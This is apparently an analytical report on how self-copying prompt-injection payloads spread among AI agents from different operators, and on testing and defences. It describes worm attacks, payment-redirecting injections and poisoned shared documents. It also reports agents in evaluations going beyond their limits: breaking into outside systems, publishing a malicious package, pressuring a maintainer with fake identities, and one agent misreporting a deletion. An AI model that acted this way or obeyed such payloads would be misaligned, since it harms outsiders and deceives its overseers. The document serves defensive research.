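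If the hotel's agent omits the label, the booking agent receives the reviewer's claim as the hotel's own statement, and later signatures only confirm who relayed it. The booking agent could treat all unlabelled text as untrusted, but it would then have trouble working with any hotel that had not adopted labels.

### Asking the traveller again

Unit 42 considers human approval the most effective defence for sensitive actions, provided the approval request goes through a channel the model cannot influence. The traveller's phone could display a fixed notice with the name of the file and the address that would receive it. If the assistant wrote the notice, it might describe the attacker's demand as a routine check-in step. AppOmni also advises ServiceNow's customers to require approval before an agent changes records or sends email.

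This slows the chain, which may stop until the traveller looks at the phone. People who get frequent notices also learn to approve them without reading. Even a careful traveller may not know whether this hotel needs a passport scan, and would have to call the hotel on a number that did not come from the agents.

A single setting can remove the protection. ServiceNow has an option, off by default, that makes an agent run all its tools without approval if any one of them is set to run that way. In a chain of operators, each approval step covers only its own agent's actions. The traveller's notice can stop the assistant from sending the scan even if the travel company and the hotel never ask anyone for approval. If the traveller's assistant has no such step, the other operators cannot easily add one, because their agents reach the traveller only through the assistant.

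## Why can no single party test the whole population?

The traveller could test the assistant with poisoned hotel reviews before trusting it with a passport scan. But the booking agent and the hotel's agent belong to other companies, which would have to run their own tests. Even if all three agents passed separately, they could still fail when they work together.

No single party can remove this doubt by testing the agents in every combination. There are too many combinations, no tester has access to all the agents, the agents keep changing, and nobody can give permission on behalf of every operator. More computing power would help with the number of combinations, but not with access or permission.

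### Counting the combinations

Take an ecosystem with only 30 types of agent, where a type is one model in one harness. These types form

30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs

and

30 × 29 × 28 / 6 = 4,060 triples.

Testing the hotel example requires a triple, because the false claim passes through the hotel's agent and the booking agent before it reaches the assistant. The order matters because each agent may reword what it passes on. Each triple has six possible orders, so there are 24,360 chains. If operators use four versions of each type, there are 120 variants and about 1.7 million chains. Running each chain 50 times, as Zhang and colleagues did with each combination in AgentWorm, would take about 84 million trials. These counts don't include the private instructions and tools that each operator adds.

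Two measurements per type, or 60 in all, would be enough if the chance of infection were the sender's infectiousness times the receiver's susceptibility, but researchers have not yet established whether it is.

*Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulator that publishes a few reference agents and lets each developer test its own agent against them in private. Two agents that both work with the references may not work with each other. In one simulation, warehouse robots came in 256 designs that differed only in which nearby cells had to be clear before the robot moved. Of these, 38 designs worked with copies of themselves, but the largest group in which every design worked with every other had only five members. Some robots gave way to the left and others to the right, and problems arose when the two kinds met.

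These collisions and deadlocks were not attacks, but an infection can also depend on which agents interact. AgentWorm's asymptomatic carriers spread the payload without running its harmful command, so one would pass a test that looks only for harmful actions. It could then infect an agent that trusts it but ignores strangers. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on groups of agents, cites an attack whose fragments are harmless until the agents combine them.

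Li and colleagues also prove that well-chosen reference agents can solve the problem. In the warehouse, all the designs that passed testing with one pair of references also worked with each other. But only five of the 256 designs passed, and good references are much harder to find for more complicated agents. The proof also assumes that no new kinds of agent appear.

### What each party can see and stop

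Even with unlimited computing power, a tester needs access to the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, concludes that no single organisation can evaluate a system that contains other organisations' agents. An organisation can't inspect the others' agents or run them in its own test environment. It can build stand-ins, but the results then depend on its guesses about how the real agents are configured.

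The table shows what each party can normally see and stop as an infection passes between operators.

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Text entering and leaving its model, if the model runs on its servers | Acceptance, by training later models to resist; a customer's access | Agents on other developers' models or on downloaded copies of its own |
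| Harness maintainer | Usually nothing, because agents run on operators' computers | Storage, by changing the default settings | Operators who don't update or who change the settings back |
| Operator | Every stage inside its own agent | Every stage inside its own agent | What the sender read earlier and what later recipients do |
| Platform | Which accounts posted or downloaded something | Further exposure on its own site | Whether an agent accepted, stored or executed the payload |
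| Protocol body | No messages | Nothing directly, though it can add checks to the standard | All live traffic |
| Regulator | What companies report or the law lets it demand | Activity by companies within its jurisdiction | Operators abroad and incidents that nobody reports |

A model developer could trace a hop between two operators' agents by itself if both ran on its servers and its contracts let it examine the text. If its models ran 30% of all agents and agents met at random, it could trace 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of hops this way, and only 2.7% of two-hop chains, which involve three agents. Reid and colleagues discuss a proposal to map which agents influence which, but in an open ecosystem no single platform has the data to do this.

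Regulators and other outsiders depend heavily on what companies disclose. The company Manifold Security listed 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. Companies took a median of 70 days to disclose these incidents and gave the exact model and version in only 12% of them, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent exceeds its limits. The definition excludes actions that an adversary directs, according to an opinion article, Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. It would therefore not cover an agent that follows an attacker's payload.

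Researchers have mostly avoided the access problem by testing populations they own. The 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond, Chan and colleagues, had already focused on interactions between agents, but 42 of the 44 security evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined used a fixed set of agents. The other two let agents create a limited number of new ones, all under one administrator. These tests provide little evidence about how unknown agents join a population, gain trust or lose access.

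### Agents that change during the test

When one of the 30 types gets an update, a tester has to repeat the 29 pairs and 406 triples that include it. If every type gets one update a month, the tester has to run 12,180 triples a month, three times the original number. Some changes are also unannounced, as with the MCP server that ran with 15 different sets of packages in five weeks.

An agent's surroundings can also change after it is tested. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of similar agents. Six months later, it competes with dozens of agents that have adapted their strategies, so the old result is weak evidence of how it will behave. They also cite research by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, which found that signs of AI authorship in MCP servers rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.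 As agents write more of the tools that other agents use, deploying agents changes what needs testing.

### Evaluations that reached outsiders

A test on the live population would use the real agents in their current versions. Zenity Labs ran one on Moltbook with a harmless link. But a test of spread has to get other people's agents to save text and pass it on, and each operator can consent only for its own agents. In several evaluations in 2026, agents reached outsiders who had not consented.

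AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of hacking skills that the institute ran 122 times in July, using seven models. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it judged that several cases came close to causing harm.

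Agents also used what other agents had left in public. One posted instructions for reusing its accounts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and later agents followed them. OpenAI (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another lab's agent had left there. An agent running one developer's model therefore affected an agent running another's, although nobody had planned for them to interact. This was not an infection, because AISI ran both agents on the same challenge, and OpenAI does not report that Sol passed anything on.

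Also in July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six responsible. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. The package ran on 15 outside systems before PyPI removed it after about an hour. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. In October, agents in an evaluation involving Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents accessed no private data.

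The July incidents cast doubt on relying on instructions to contain a test of spread. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. But AISI's prompt did name the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they weren't, although it gave no rules for using the internet. The incidents happened in hacking tests with safeguards switched off, so they don't show how often a test of spread would go wrong.

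Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI later found Mythos 5 continued its attacks even after repeatedly receiving information that the targets were real people unrelated to the test. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. A tester therefore can't assume that precautions that contain one model will contain another.

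A quick shutdown also helps less if the text can copy itself. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of the first alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. Agents that wake every 30 minutes would have had more than 100 chances to copy a payload in those three days. Turning off AISI's machines would not have removed any copies on other machines.

### Testing less than everything

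Engineers rarely test every possible combination, and operators may not need to either. They could attack each agent with hostile text, test a sample of the interactions between agents, and limit the damage any one agent can do. Reid and colleagues recommend parts of this approach for open environments, advising organisations to treat every outside agent as potentially hostile and to set hard limits on how often their own agents act and how many resources they consume.

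Testers can deal with the large number of combinations by sampling. If a tester runs 300 randomly chosen meetings and sees no infection, they can be 95% confident that infection would occur in fewer than about 1% of such meetings, however many possible pairings there are.

Limits on contact also become more practical when agents resist hostile text. If 40% of contacts lead to infection and an agent stays infected for 20 cycles, the reproduction number stays below 1 only if the agent contacts fewer than one new agent every eight cycles. The driver's assistant would have trouble collecting quotes at that rate. If better resistance cuts the 40% to 2%, the assistant can contact two new agents every cycle and the reproduction number still stays below 1.

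A random sample requires a list to draw from, and nobody has a list of all the agents in an open ecosystem. A small sample can also miss the few agents that matter most, such as a parts supplier's agent that exchanges messages with 100 garages. Limits on individual agents don't cap the total damage. If 10,000 infected agents can each spend €20 without approval, an attacker can take €200,000. Reid and colleagues add that an operator trying to halt a failure across several platforms might lack legal protection.

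### When spread depends on how many agents are infected

The most serious gap in this approach is that it misses behaviour that changes as an infection becomes common. A test with one hostile agent measures only how other agents respond to a single source. Tran describes early research in which a small, committed minority of agents could overturn a group's conventions once the minority passed a critical size. Similarly, the driver's assistant might reject a false claim about brake pads from one garage but accept it once several garages have made it.

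Suppose each agent in a population of 1,000 reads messages from ten random others per cycle and adopts the claim only if at least three of them repeat it. Infected agents always repeat it, and operators clean 5% of them per cycle. The table shows the results.

| Agents already infected | New infections per cycle | Agents cleaned per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 63 | 5 |

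The tipping point is about 22 infected agents. A researcher who infects one agent, or even ten, will usually see the claim die out and may conclude that the population is safe. An attacker who starts with 30 can expect the claim to spread to most of the population. Thirty accounts may be easy to get, since the largest coordinated operation on Moltbook posted under 136 names.

Real agents may not follow such a simple rule, and the research Tran describes was about conventions, not payloads. A widespread infection could also make agents and operators more suspicious, which would slow it down. In both cases, a success rate measured with one infected agent would be wrong for a later stage of the outbreak. To find a tipping point, a researcher has to repeat the test with different numbers of agents infected at the start, which requires control of the whole population.

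## What can shared sandboxes and simulated marketplaces show?

Researchers can control a whole population of agents by building it in a *sandbox*, a closed environment where agents can act without affecting anyone outside. They can read every message, choose how many agents start out infected and rerun the test. A shared sandbox would also admit agents from several developers. Three well-documented experiments from 2025 and 2026 show how easily agents in a group can be misled, but none measured how an attack spreads among agents from different developers.

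### A market with simulated customers

Researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University built a market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for restaurants or building contractors (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic Marketplace*). The customer's agent searches a catalogue, writes to some of the businesses, receives proposals and pays for one. Every step goes through a central server, which gives the researchers a complete record. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

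The researchers can also calculate how good each purchase was. A business suits a customer only if it offers everything the customer asked for, and the customer's benefit is

value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 for a suitable business and 0 for any other. They set the value at twice the average price of the requested items. A customer who pays $18 for a suitable meal that costs $20 on average therefore gains 40 − 18 = $22. If the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating the customer wanted, the customer loses $18.

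To test manipulation, the researchers changed how a business described itself. They compared an honest description with ones that used false credentials, invented popularity, frightening claims about competitors, or a mild or strong prompt injection. According to a shorter account, Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, prompt injection redirected every payment to the manipulative business when the agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-4B. False credentials and invented popularity also worked on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, but in the restaurant market the strong injection left honest businesses with an average of 1.6 payments out of three.

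The attacks had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Microsoft attributes this result to Sonnet 4 in its text but to Sonnet 4.5 in its chart and the full paper. Qwen3-14B also sent manipulators very little money, but only because it rarely managed to buy anything.

None of the models is newer than 2025. The manipulation tests were also much smaller than the market's size suggests. The researchers ran each experiment five times, with at most three payments per run, so each result is probably based on about 15 purchases.

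The same caution applies to the paper's best-known finding, that the first business to send a proposal had a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In the contractor market, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, only a 4.5-fold advantage. Those percentages match 9 and 2 purchases out of 15, so one different choice would change the ratio considerably. Still, every model that reliably completed purchases strongly favoured the first proposal. An attacker could exploit this bias by replying faster than honest businesses.

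Models in the market also differed in how many businesses they contacted. When a search could return 100 results, Gemini 2.5 Flash sent more than 110 messages per customer, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o sent about five to ten. These differences affect *c*, the number of contacts in the formula for the reproduction number, but most tests of resistance measure only *p*, the chance that a contact leads to infection. Suppose one agent contacts 110 businesses with a 1% chance of infection each time, and another contacts eight with a 5% chance each time. The first agent has a 67% chance of being infected at least once and the second a 34% chance, although the first is five times as resistant per contact.

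### From a bad purchase to an infection

A redirected payment shows that an agent read an attacker's text and acted on it, but not that the agent stored the text or passed it on. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the attack ended with the payment because customers' agents did not write to each other and no agent learned from earlier purchases.

The researchers report results for one model at a time and describe no run that mixed models. The software would allow a mix, because any program that uses the server's message format can register as an agent. It is open source, so another team could adapt it to study spread. For example, if business agents remembered their conversations, an instruction from one customer's agent could influence what a business's agent told the next customer.

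### Live attacks on groups of agents

Agents in a newly started simulation have no history, but two other teams attacked groups of agents that had already built up memories and interacted with people and each other. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents and invited 20 researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Each agent had its own virtual machine and email account, and talked with people and other agents on the chat service Discord.

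Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents activated every few minutes to post on a forum, send messages, trade and vote on each other's reputations. Many had weeks of history.

| Study | Who took part | Models | What the researchers recorded | Furthest spread of an attack |
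|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Simulated customers and businesses; anyone can run the software | One model per reported result | Every search, message, proposal and payment | Not tested |
| Shapira and colleagues | Six agents set up for the study, and 20 researchers | Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on separate Discord servers | Chats, emails and the agents' files | One agent sent a tainted document to another |
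| Microsoft Research | Agents on an internal company platform | Several GPT models | Messages and system logs | One message passed through six agents |

The clearest example of an attack spreading from agent to agent comes from Microsoft's platform. The attacker messaged one agent, telling it to hand over private data from its owner's wallet and forward the instructions to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached limits on how many actions they could take.

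This is good evidence that a payload can make several hops without further help from the attacker. But the instructions asked each agent to forward the message to only one other, so the number of agents spreading it at any moment did not grow. Microsoft Research does not report a success rate over repeated runs or whether the agents kept the instructions afterwards. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a later post by some of the same researchers, puts the spread at more than 100 agents, whereas the original account gives six agents and more than 100 calls to a model.

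In *Agents of Chaos*, a visitor persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the visitor later added harmful instructions to the document. Ash then removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, without being told to. As with AgentWorm's web links, the payload was stored in one place outside the agents, where the attacker could change it. The paper does not report that Jarvis followed the instructions, so the case shows Ash passing on the link but not a second infection.

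In another test, the attack failed at the first step. A researcher asked an agent to publish an announcement containing disguised instructions for other agents, but the agent decoded the text and refused. One refusal is weak evidence of safety. Several researchers had failed to trick an agent by impersonating its owner before one succeeded by opening a new private channel, where the agent could not see its earlier suspicions.

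Resistance can spread between agents too. One of the Claude agents, Doug, warned the other, Mira, that a researcher was making suspicious requests for files, and Mira agreed to stop complying. On Microsoft's platform, an agent's post about privacy became one of the most popular on the forum, and other agents later repeated its language when they refused attacks that had worked before.

Attackers can exploit the same tendency to listen to other agents. Microsoft's researchers set up three fake agents that vouched for each other in a supposed audit. Many of the agents they contacted cooperated, and one added the attacker's text to its own instructions. In another test, a false accusation against an agent drew 299 comments from 42 agents. One agent wrote 108 of them, so the comment count would greatly overstate how many agents had accepted the claim.

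### A test that counts infections

A contagion test would combine the full records of a simulated market with agents like those in the live experiments. If 40% of agents in real use run on a certain model in a certain harness with the default settings, then 24 agents in a 60-agent test should do the same. Nobody knows the real shares exactly, so the host would have to estimate them from platform records and repeat the test with several plausible mixes. The pattern of contacts between agents, including any hubs, should also match real use.

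In each run, the host gives the payload to one randomly chosen agent. The payload is an instruction to save a meaningless code and include it in later messages to other agents. To look for a tipping point, the host would do separate runs that start with more infected agents.

The code does no damage and is easy to find, but agents may repeat it without obeying the request to spread it, for instance when they quote a message. To measure how often this happens, some runs should include the code without any request to pass it on. A model might also pass on a harmless code but refuse anything dangerous, so a second payload should ask for an action that an operator would forbid, such as sending a private file. The file should be fake, and the host should control the address it is sent to.

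Searching for the code would still miss attacks that agents put into their own words. On Microsoft's platform, an attacker asked one agent to collect information about another agent's owner. The first agent turned this request into a friendly questionnaire, and nothing in its messages pointed to the attacker. The host would also have to follow requests through a sample of conversations.

The host can check for infection without disturbing the run by copying each agent, restarting the copy and seeing whether it passes the payload to a new agent. Asking the agents what they did is not enough. For example, an agent named Ash claimed to have deleted a secret that its owner could still see in the mailbox.

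The host should record how many agents received the payload and how many became infected at each hop, because a low final total could mean either that agents resisted the payload or that they rarely encountered it.

Comparing the mix with matched uniform populations, one for each model, takes many runs because an infection that starts with one agent often dies out by chance. If it takes off 30% of the time, the chance that ten runs all miss it is

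0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3%.

With about 90 runs of each population, an experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 30% and a 50% chance of an attack taking off, at the usual 5% significance level. Ten uniform populations and one mix would need 990 runs. If each of the 60 agents takes 50 turns per run, that is about 3 million turns, or about $150,000 at an assumed five cents a turn. Staff and the search for effective payloads would cost extra.

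That search matters because agents that resist familiar tactics can still fail against strange ones. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 agents buy and sell coffee beans in pairs. Over 1,000 rounds without special tactics, no agent accepted a deal that left it worse off. They then used a model to generate about 30,000 tactics from 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many on unrelated subjects. When buyers used these tactics, some sellers accepted prices below what the beans were worth to them. One buyer, for example, claimed that a mathematical limit in its payment system prevented a higher offer. A contagion test with a fixed set of payloads could likewise become too easy, so the host should keep developing new payloads and keep some secret.

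### What the results could miss

Agents may behave differently if they recognise a test. When a researcher emailed Doug and claimed that an impostor had taken over its owner's accounts, Doug replied, "If this is a test of whether I'll fall for social engineering: I won't." Such suspicion could make infection rates lower in a sandbox than in real use, but an agent that thinks nothing is real might also be more willing to cause harm. The host could remove likely signs of a test, such as invented company names and empty mailboxes, and see whether the infection rate changes. If it does, the original rate partly reflects the artificial setting.

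Agents in a sandbox also lack much of the information a real operator's agent has. The driver's assistant may have years of emails and earlier dealings with a garage, which could help it notice an odd request or make it trust the garage too much. The host can't copy those emails without exposing private information about the driver and others. Invented histories would help, but they might leave out the details that determine whether an agent accepts a payload.

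A population with a real history is hard to test twice, because attacks change it. On Microsoft's platform, the privacy post that made agents more cautious grew out of discussion of the researchers' own attacks. A second run would have tested agents that the first run had already changed. Researchers can repeat the test fairly only if they restore every agent and the forum to their earlier state.

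Simulated incentives can also mislead. In Bansal and colleagues' market, a restaurant that lied about its credentials risked no bad reviews or lawsuits, and no customer lost real money. Real operators may also step in. In one *Agents of Chaos* case, a researcher pressed Ash to leave its Discord server, and Ash spent more than an hour promising to go. It dropped the promise as soon as its owner told it to stay. A simulation without owners would omit such corrections and could overstate how long infections last. It would also omit people who ignore warnings or approve harmful requests.

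### Getting companies to take part

Developers and operators may not want to hand over agents whose instructions and tools contain trade secrets. They could keep the agents on their own servers and connect them to the sandbox over the network, but the host would then see only the messages. As a compromise, each company could run a small program, supplied by the host, that searches its agent's files for the code and reports only whether it is there. Companies would have to let an independent auditor check that they had not altered the program or submitted an agent specially prepared for the test.

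Companies must also agree to publication before they see their results. Suppose seven agents have an infection rate of 10% and three have a rate of 60%. The average is 25%, but it would fall to 10% if the companies behind those three withdrew. The host could give companies time to fix a weakness before publishing, as security researchers often do, without letting them suppress the finding.

Microsoft already has a suitable platform, and Microsoft Research works with universities on privacy leaks and collusion among agents. Competitors might object to giving Microsoft their agents. A university would be more neutral, but Shapira and colleagues found that even six agents needed frequent human help with installation and email, so running 60 would require permanent technical staff.

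A government institute looks like a better host. The British and American institutes helped with the public competition in which participants attacked 13 models, and its organisers published how often attacks succeeded against named models from several developers. This is some evidence that companies will accept public comparisons, but a contagion test would require access to whole agents, not only models. The institute would also have to cut the sandbox off from the open internet, because agents in recent evaluations reached outsiders.

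The Agentic AI Foundation could collect money for the facility from its members, many of whom would benefit from knowing whether their agents can infect each other. But the members also have a reason to prefer reassuring results, so they should pay a fixed fee before the runs start and have no say in which payloads the institute uses or what it publishes.

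## Which defences reduce the spread, and who has to adopt them?

A defence slows an infection only if it lowers R₀, by reducing contacts (*c*), the chance of infection per contact (*p*) or the time an agent stays infected (*D*). Some common defences barely affect any of these. They protect the operator who installs them, but that operator's agent keeps infecting others.

### Model developers

A developer that trains a model to refuse payloads lowers *p* for every agent that runs on it, and operators don't have to do anything. Papadopoulos and colleagues could not evolve a payload that spread on Claude Sonnet 4.6, even when the requested action was harmless, because the model refused the self-copying itself. They also expect general work against jailbreaks to help, since a harmful payload has to get past the same safety training.

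Attackers can avoid the safeguards companies apply to models on their own servers by running an openly available model on local machines. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that does this. It spreads more slowly than a traditional worm because its model needs time to reason, so operators have longer to install patches. According to the paper, this extra time is likely to shrink as hardware and models become more efficient.

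### Harness maintainers

OpenClaw includes two controls that might stop AgentWorm, and Zhang and colleagues tested both on four models. One either limits an agent to a short list of harmless commands or blocks all commands. The other is a sandbox that runs the agent's tools in a disposable container.

| Stage of the attack | Default settings | Commands restricted | Tools in a container |
|---|---|---|---|
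| Agent saved the payload | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Agent executed it | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent passed it on | 76% | 70% | 0% |

Restricting commands protected the agent's computer but hardly affected the spread. OpenClaw uses separate tools to edit files and run commands, so agents could still write the payload into their instruction files and send it to others.

The container worked because it does not depend on the model's judgement. Even if an agent follows all of the attacker's instructions, it edits only a temporary copy of its instruction file. The harness discards that copy when the session ends, and the agent loads the original file at the next start.

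This protection would fail if an attacker found a way out of the container, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. It also may not stop a payload that spreads within a single session. On Microsoft's internal platform, six agents forwarded a malicious message to each other within minutes, and they may never have needed to save it. The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* spread the attack through shared documents, which they must be able to edit for their work.

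### Operators

An operator can also add a warning to an agent's instructions. Papadopoulos and colleagues added one paragraph to OpenClaw's default text. It described mind viruses as patterns of thought that try to spread themselves. Agents with this paragraph were almost completely immune to the action payloads, even those the researchers evolved specifically to overcome it.

In many cases, the warned agent also cured the infected one by persuading it to rewrite its instruction file. One cured agent recorded how the payload had deceived it, named the agent that had caught the problem, and resolved not to follow its own file blindly. The warning can therefore lower both *D* and *p*.

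The researchers did not try payloads built from existing jailbreaks or prompt injections, and they call for stronger searches to test the warning. They did little testing with long conversations or long-lived agents, and an agent with months of accumulated files might give a one-paragraph warning less weight. Infection rates also don't measure whether the warning makes agents refuse honest requests to pass something on, such as a real recall notice for brake pads.

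Written rules were much less effective against AgentWorm. Zhang and colleagues took three sets of rules from the OpenClaw community, each stricter than the last, and tested each set 180 times. Without any rules, the attack succeeded in 65% of trials. General advice to be careful reduced this to 55%. Telling agents to treat outside content as data, not instructions, reduced it to 53%, but the difference between these two sets is small enough to be chance. Explicitly banning agents from changing their own files at someone else's request reduced it to 37%.

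The rules often failed once the payload had reached the instruction file. The model then read the operator's rule and the attacker's instructions from the same file, treated them as equally authoritative, and tended to follow the attacker's because they were written as concrete steps.

Several differences could explain why a one-paragraph warning nearly eliminated mind viruses while the strictest rules left AgentWorm at 37%. The experiments used different models, and AgentWorm could retry and use malicious skills. Unlike the warning, the community rules did not describe a message that tries to spread itself, though they covered file changes and untrusted content. Testing the mind virus warning against AgentWorm could separate these explanations.

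Operators can also give an agent fewer permissions, but this mainly limits the damage a captured agent can do.

### Platforms

A platform can limit how many agents each agent reaches. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* lists such a limit among its controls for messages between agents, along with tagging messages and treating messages from other agents as data. Halving the number of contacts halves R₀ if nothing else changes, and the platform doesn't have to recognise the payload or see anyone's files. But a parts supplier's agent has good reason to message 100 garages. A low limit would disrupt its business, while exempting it would leave a hub that could pass an attack to all of them.

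Marketplaces can vet skills before listing them, which closes one route but has no effect on messages or shared documents.

### Can a cure spread from agent to agent?

In *Cowpox*, Wu and colleagues use the attack's own method to spread a harmless replacement for the altered image that agents keep choosing from their albums. The defender controls only 4 of the 128 agents. When one of these receives a suspicious image, it creates a harmless one that the album search ranks higher. Other agents then select the harmless image instead of the altered one and pass it on.

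By the fiftieth round of conversations, at most about 3% of agents were still infected, compared with 94–99% without the defence. But the defence took effect late, so infections still peaked at 55–78% of agents, and about 90% of agents were infected at some point. With 16 defending agents instead of 4, the peak fell to nearly 40%.

Wu and colleagues argue that the defender has the easier task, because a cure only has to rank highly, while the attacker's image must also produce harmful text. They tested this by letting an attacker capture a cure and build a new attack from it, and the second wave peaked well below the first.

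Ma and colleagues object that a shared cure leaves agents talking about the same few images, so it suppresses the infection without restoring their normal behaviour. In their foresight-guided defence, each agent checks itself before it talks to anyone. It simulates conversations between several invented personas and measures how varied the selected images are, using the entropy

E = −Σ P(I) × ln P(I),

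where P(I) is the share of simulated conversations that use image I. If four conversations use four different images, E is ln 4, or about 1.39. If all four use the same image, E is 0. An agent counts as infected if both this measure and the variety of its wording fall below levels typical of healthy agents. It then deletes its newest image or, if the infection seems older, repeatedly splits its album in half to find the source.

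With this defence, no more than 5.5% of agents ever became infected, and in most settings none did, because agents removed the infected images before their first conversation. The defence roughly doubled the running time. In a separate test, it also flagged 6–7% of healthy agents. These false alarms matter more when infections are rare. If 100 of 10,000 agents were infected, a 7% false alarm rate would flag about 690 healthy ones, and those agents could lose harmless images.

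Neither defence needs a single owner with access to every agent, but both experiments had conditions that an open ecosystem lacks. Cowpox depends on agents that search their albums in a similar way and that store and forward images from others. Operators who stop their agents from storing and forwarding these images to block an attack would also block the cure. An operator could install the foresight-guided defence alone, but Ma and colleagues ran it on every agent, so their results don't show how much a few protected agents would help the rest. This defence also checks whether an agent is fixated on one image, so AgentWorm would be harder to detect, because an infected agent continues its ordinary work and adds the payload to its messages.

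The mind virus cures work through ordinary conversation and don't need a common image search. But an attacker can pose as a rescuer, much as the fake auditors did in Microsoft's tests. The cured agent in *Mind Viruses* resolved to consult other agents when unsure, which helps only if those agents are honest.

### How many agents need protection?

Suppose a share *v* of agents have complete protection and all agents meet at random. Each infected agent then infects R₀ × (1 − v) others on average, and the infection dies out if this is below 1, or

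v > 1 − 1/R₀.

With an R₀ of 2, more than half of the agents need protection, and with an R₀ of 4, more than three quarters. If the protection blocks only a share *e* of infections, the requirement rises to

v > (1 − 1/R₀) / e.

The share of agents that are protected has to exceed the figure in the table. The last column is based on the effect of the strictest written rules against AgentWorm. Those rules cut its success rate from 65% to 37%, a relative reduction of 43%.

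| R₀ without protection | Blocks all infections | Blocks 90% | Blocks 43% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 23% | 26% | 54% |
| 2 | 50% | 56% | Not possible |
| 4 | 75% | 83% | Not possible |
| 21 | 95% | Not possible | Not possible |

"Not possible" means the infection can keep growing even if every operator adopts the defence. Restricting commands would do worse than any column in the table, because it reduced the share of agents that passed on the payload by only 8%.

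Stopping the spread would require complete protection of 23% to 52% of agents at the early reproduction numbers in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (1.3 to 2.1), but 95% to 97% at the threshold ratios in AgentWorm's projection (21 to 32). Under AgentWorm's assumptions, the strictest written rules would reduce the long-run share of infected agents only from about 96% to 95%.

Combining defences makes these targets easier to reach. If a platform halves the number of contacts, an R₀ of 4 becomes 2, and the share of agents that need complete protection falls from 75% to 50%.

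Protected agents that cure others could lower the target further. Suppose an infected agent infects each unprotected agent it meets with probability *p*, and each protected agent cures it with probability *q*. Even if no operator ever cleans an agent, the infection dies out when

v > p / (p + q).

If cures are as likely as infections, protecting just over half of the agents is enough to end the infection, however many others each agent meets. If cures are only a quarter as likely, the share needed rises to 80%. These calculations assume that protected agents are spread evenly through the population. If one firm protects all its agents and another protects none, the infection can persist in the second firm even when the overall share looks high enough.

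### Why operators don't protect their agents

On 27 April 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected the OpenClaw configuration files publicly indexed on GitHub. These included 36 backups of settings people had used and 14 active deployments. None of the 50 restricted commands or ran tools in a container. Of the 36 backups, 29 controlled who could connect to the agent, but this does not stop AgentWorm because the payload arrives through a conversation the agent has already accepted.

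Finding none in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and people who publish their settings may not be typical of OpenClaw's operators. But even 7% would be far below most of the levels in the table.

Operators may leave the controls off because they don't know about them or find them inconvenient. Zhang and colleagues found 14 reports of problems with OpenClaw's system for approving commands. One operator gave up on it after spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals. In another case, permanently approving one harmless command also approved the program that runs all the others.

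Even well-informed operators would have too little incentive to adopt defences, because each pays for protection that partly benefits others. Suppose a container costs the driver €5 a month in lost convenience. Without it, the assistant has a 2% chance of being infected each month, and an infection costs the driver €100, so the container saves the driver an average of €2 a month. If an infected assistant would also infect two others, and each infection would cost that assistant's operator €100, the container saves those operators another €4 a month on average. The total benefit of €6 exceeds the €5 cost, but the driver has no financial reason to use the container because only €2 of that benefit goes to the driver.

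Infections become rarer as more operators adopt containers, so operators who haven't adopted them have less to gain from doing so. If operators consider only their own losses, adoption will tend to stop before the infection dies out.

### Defaults, entry conditions and liability

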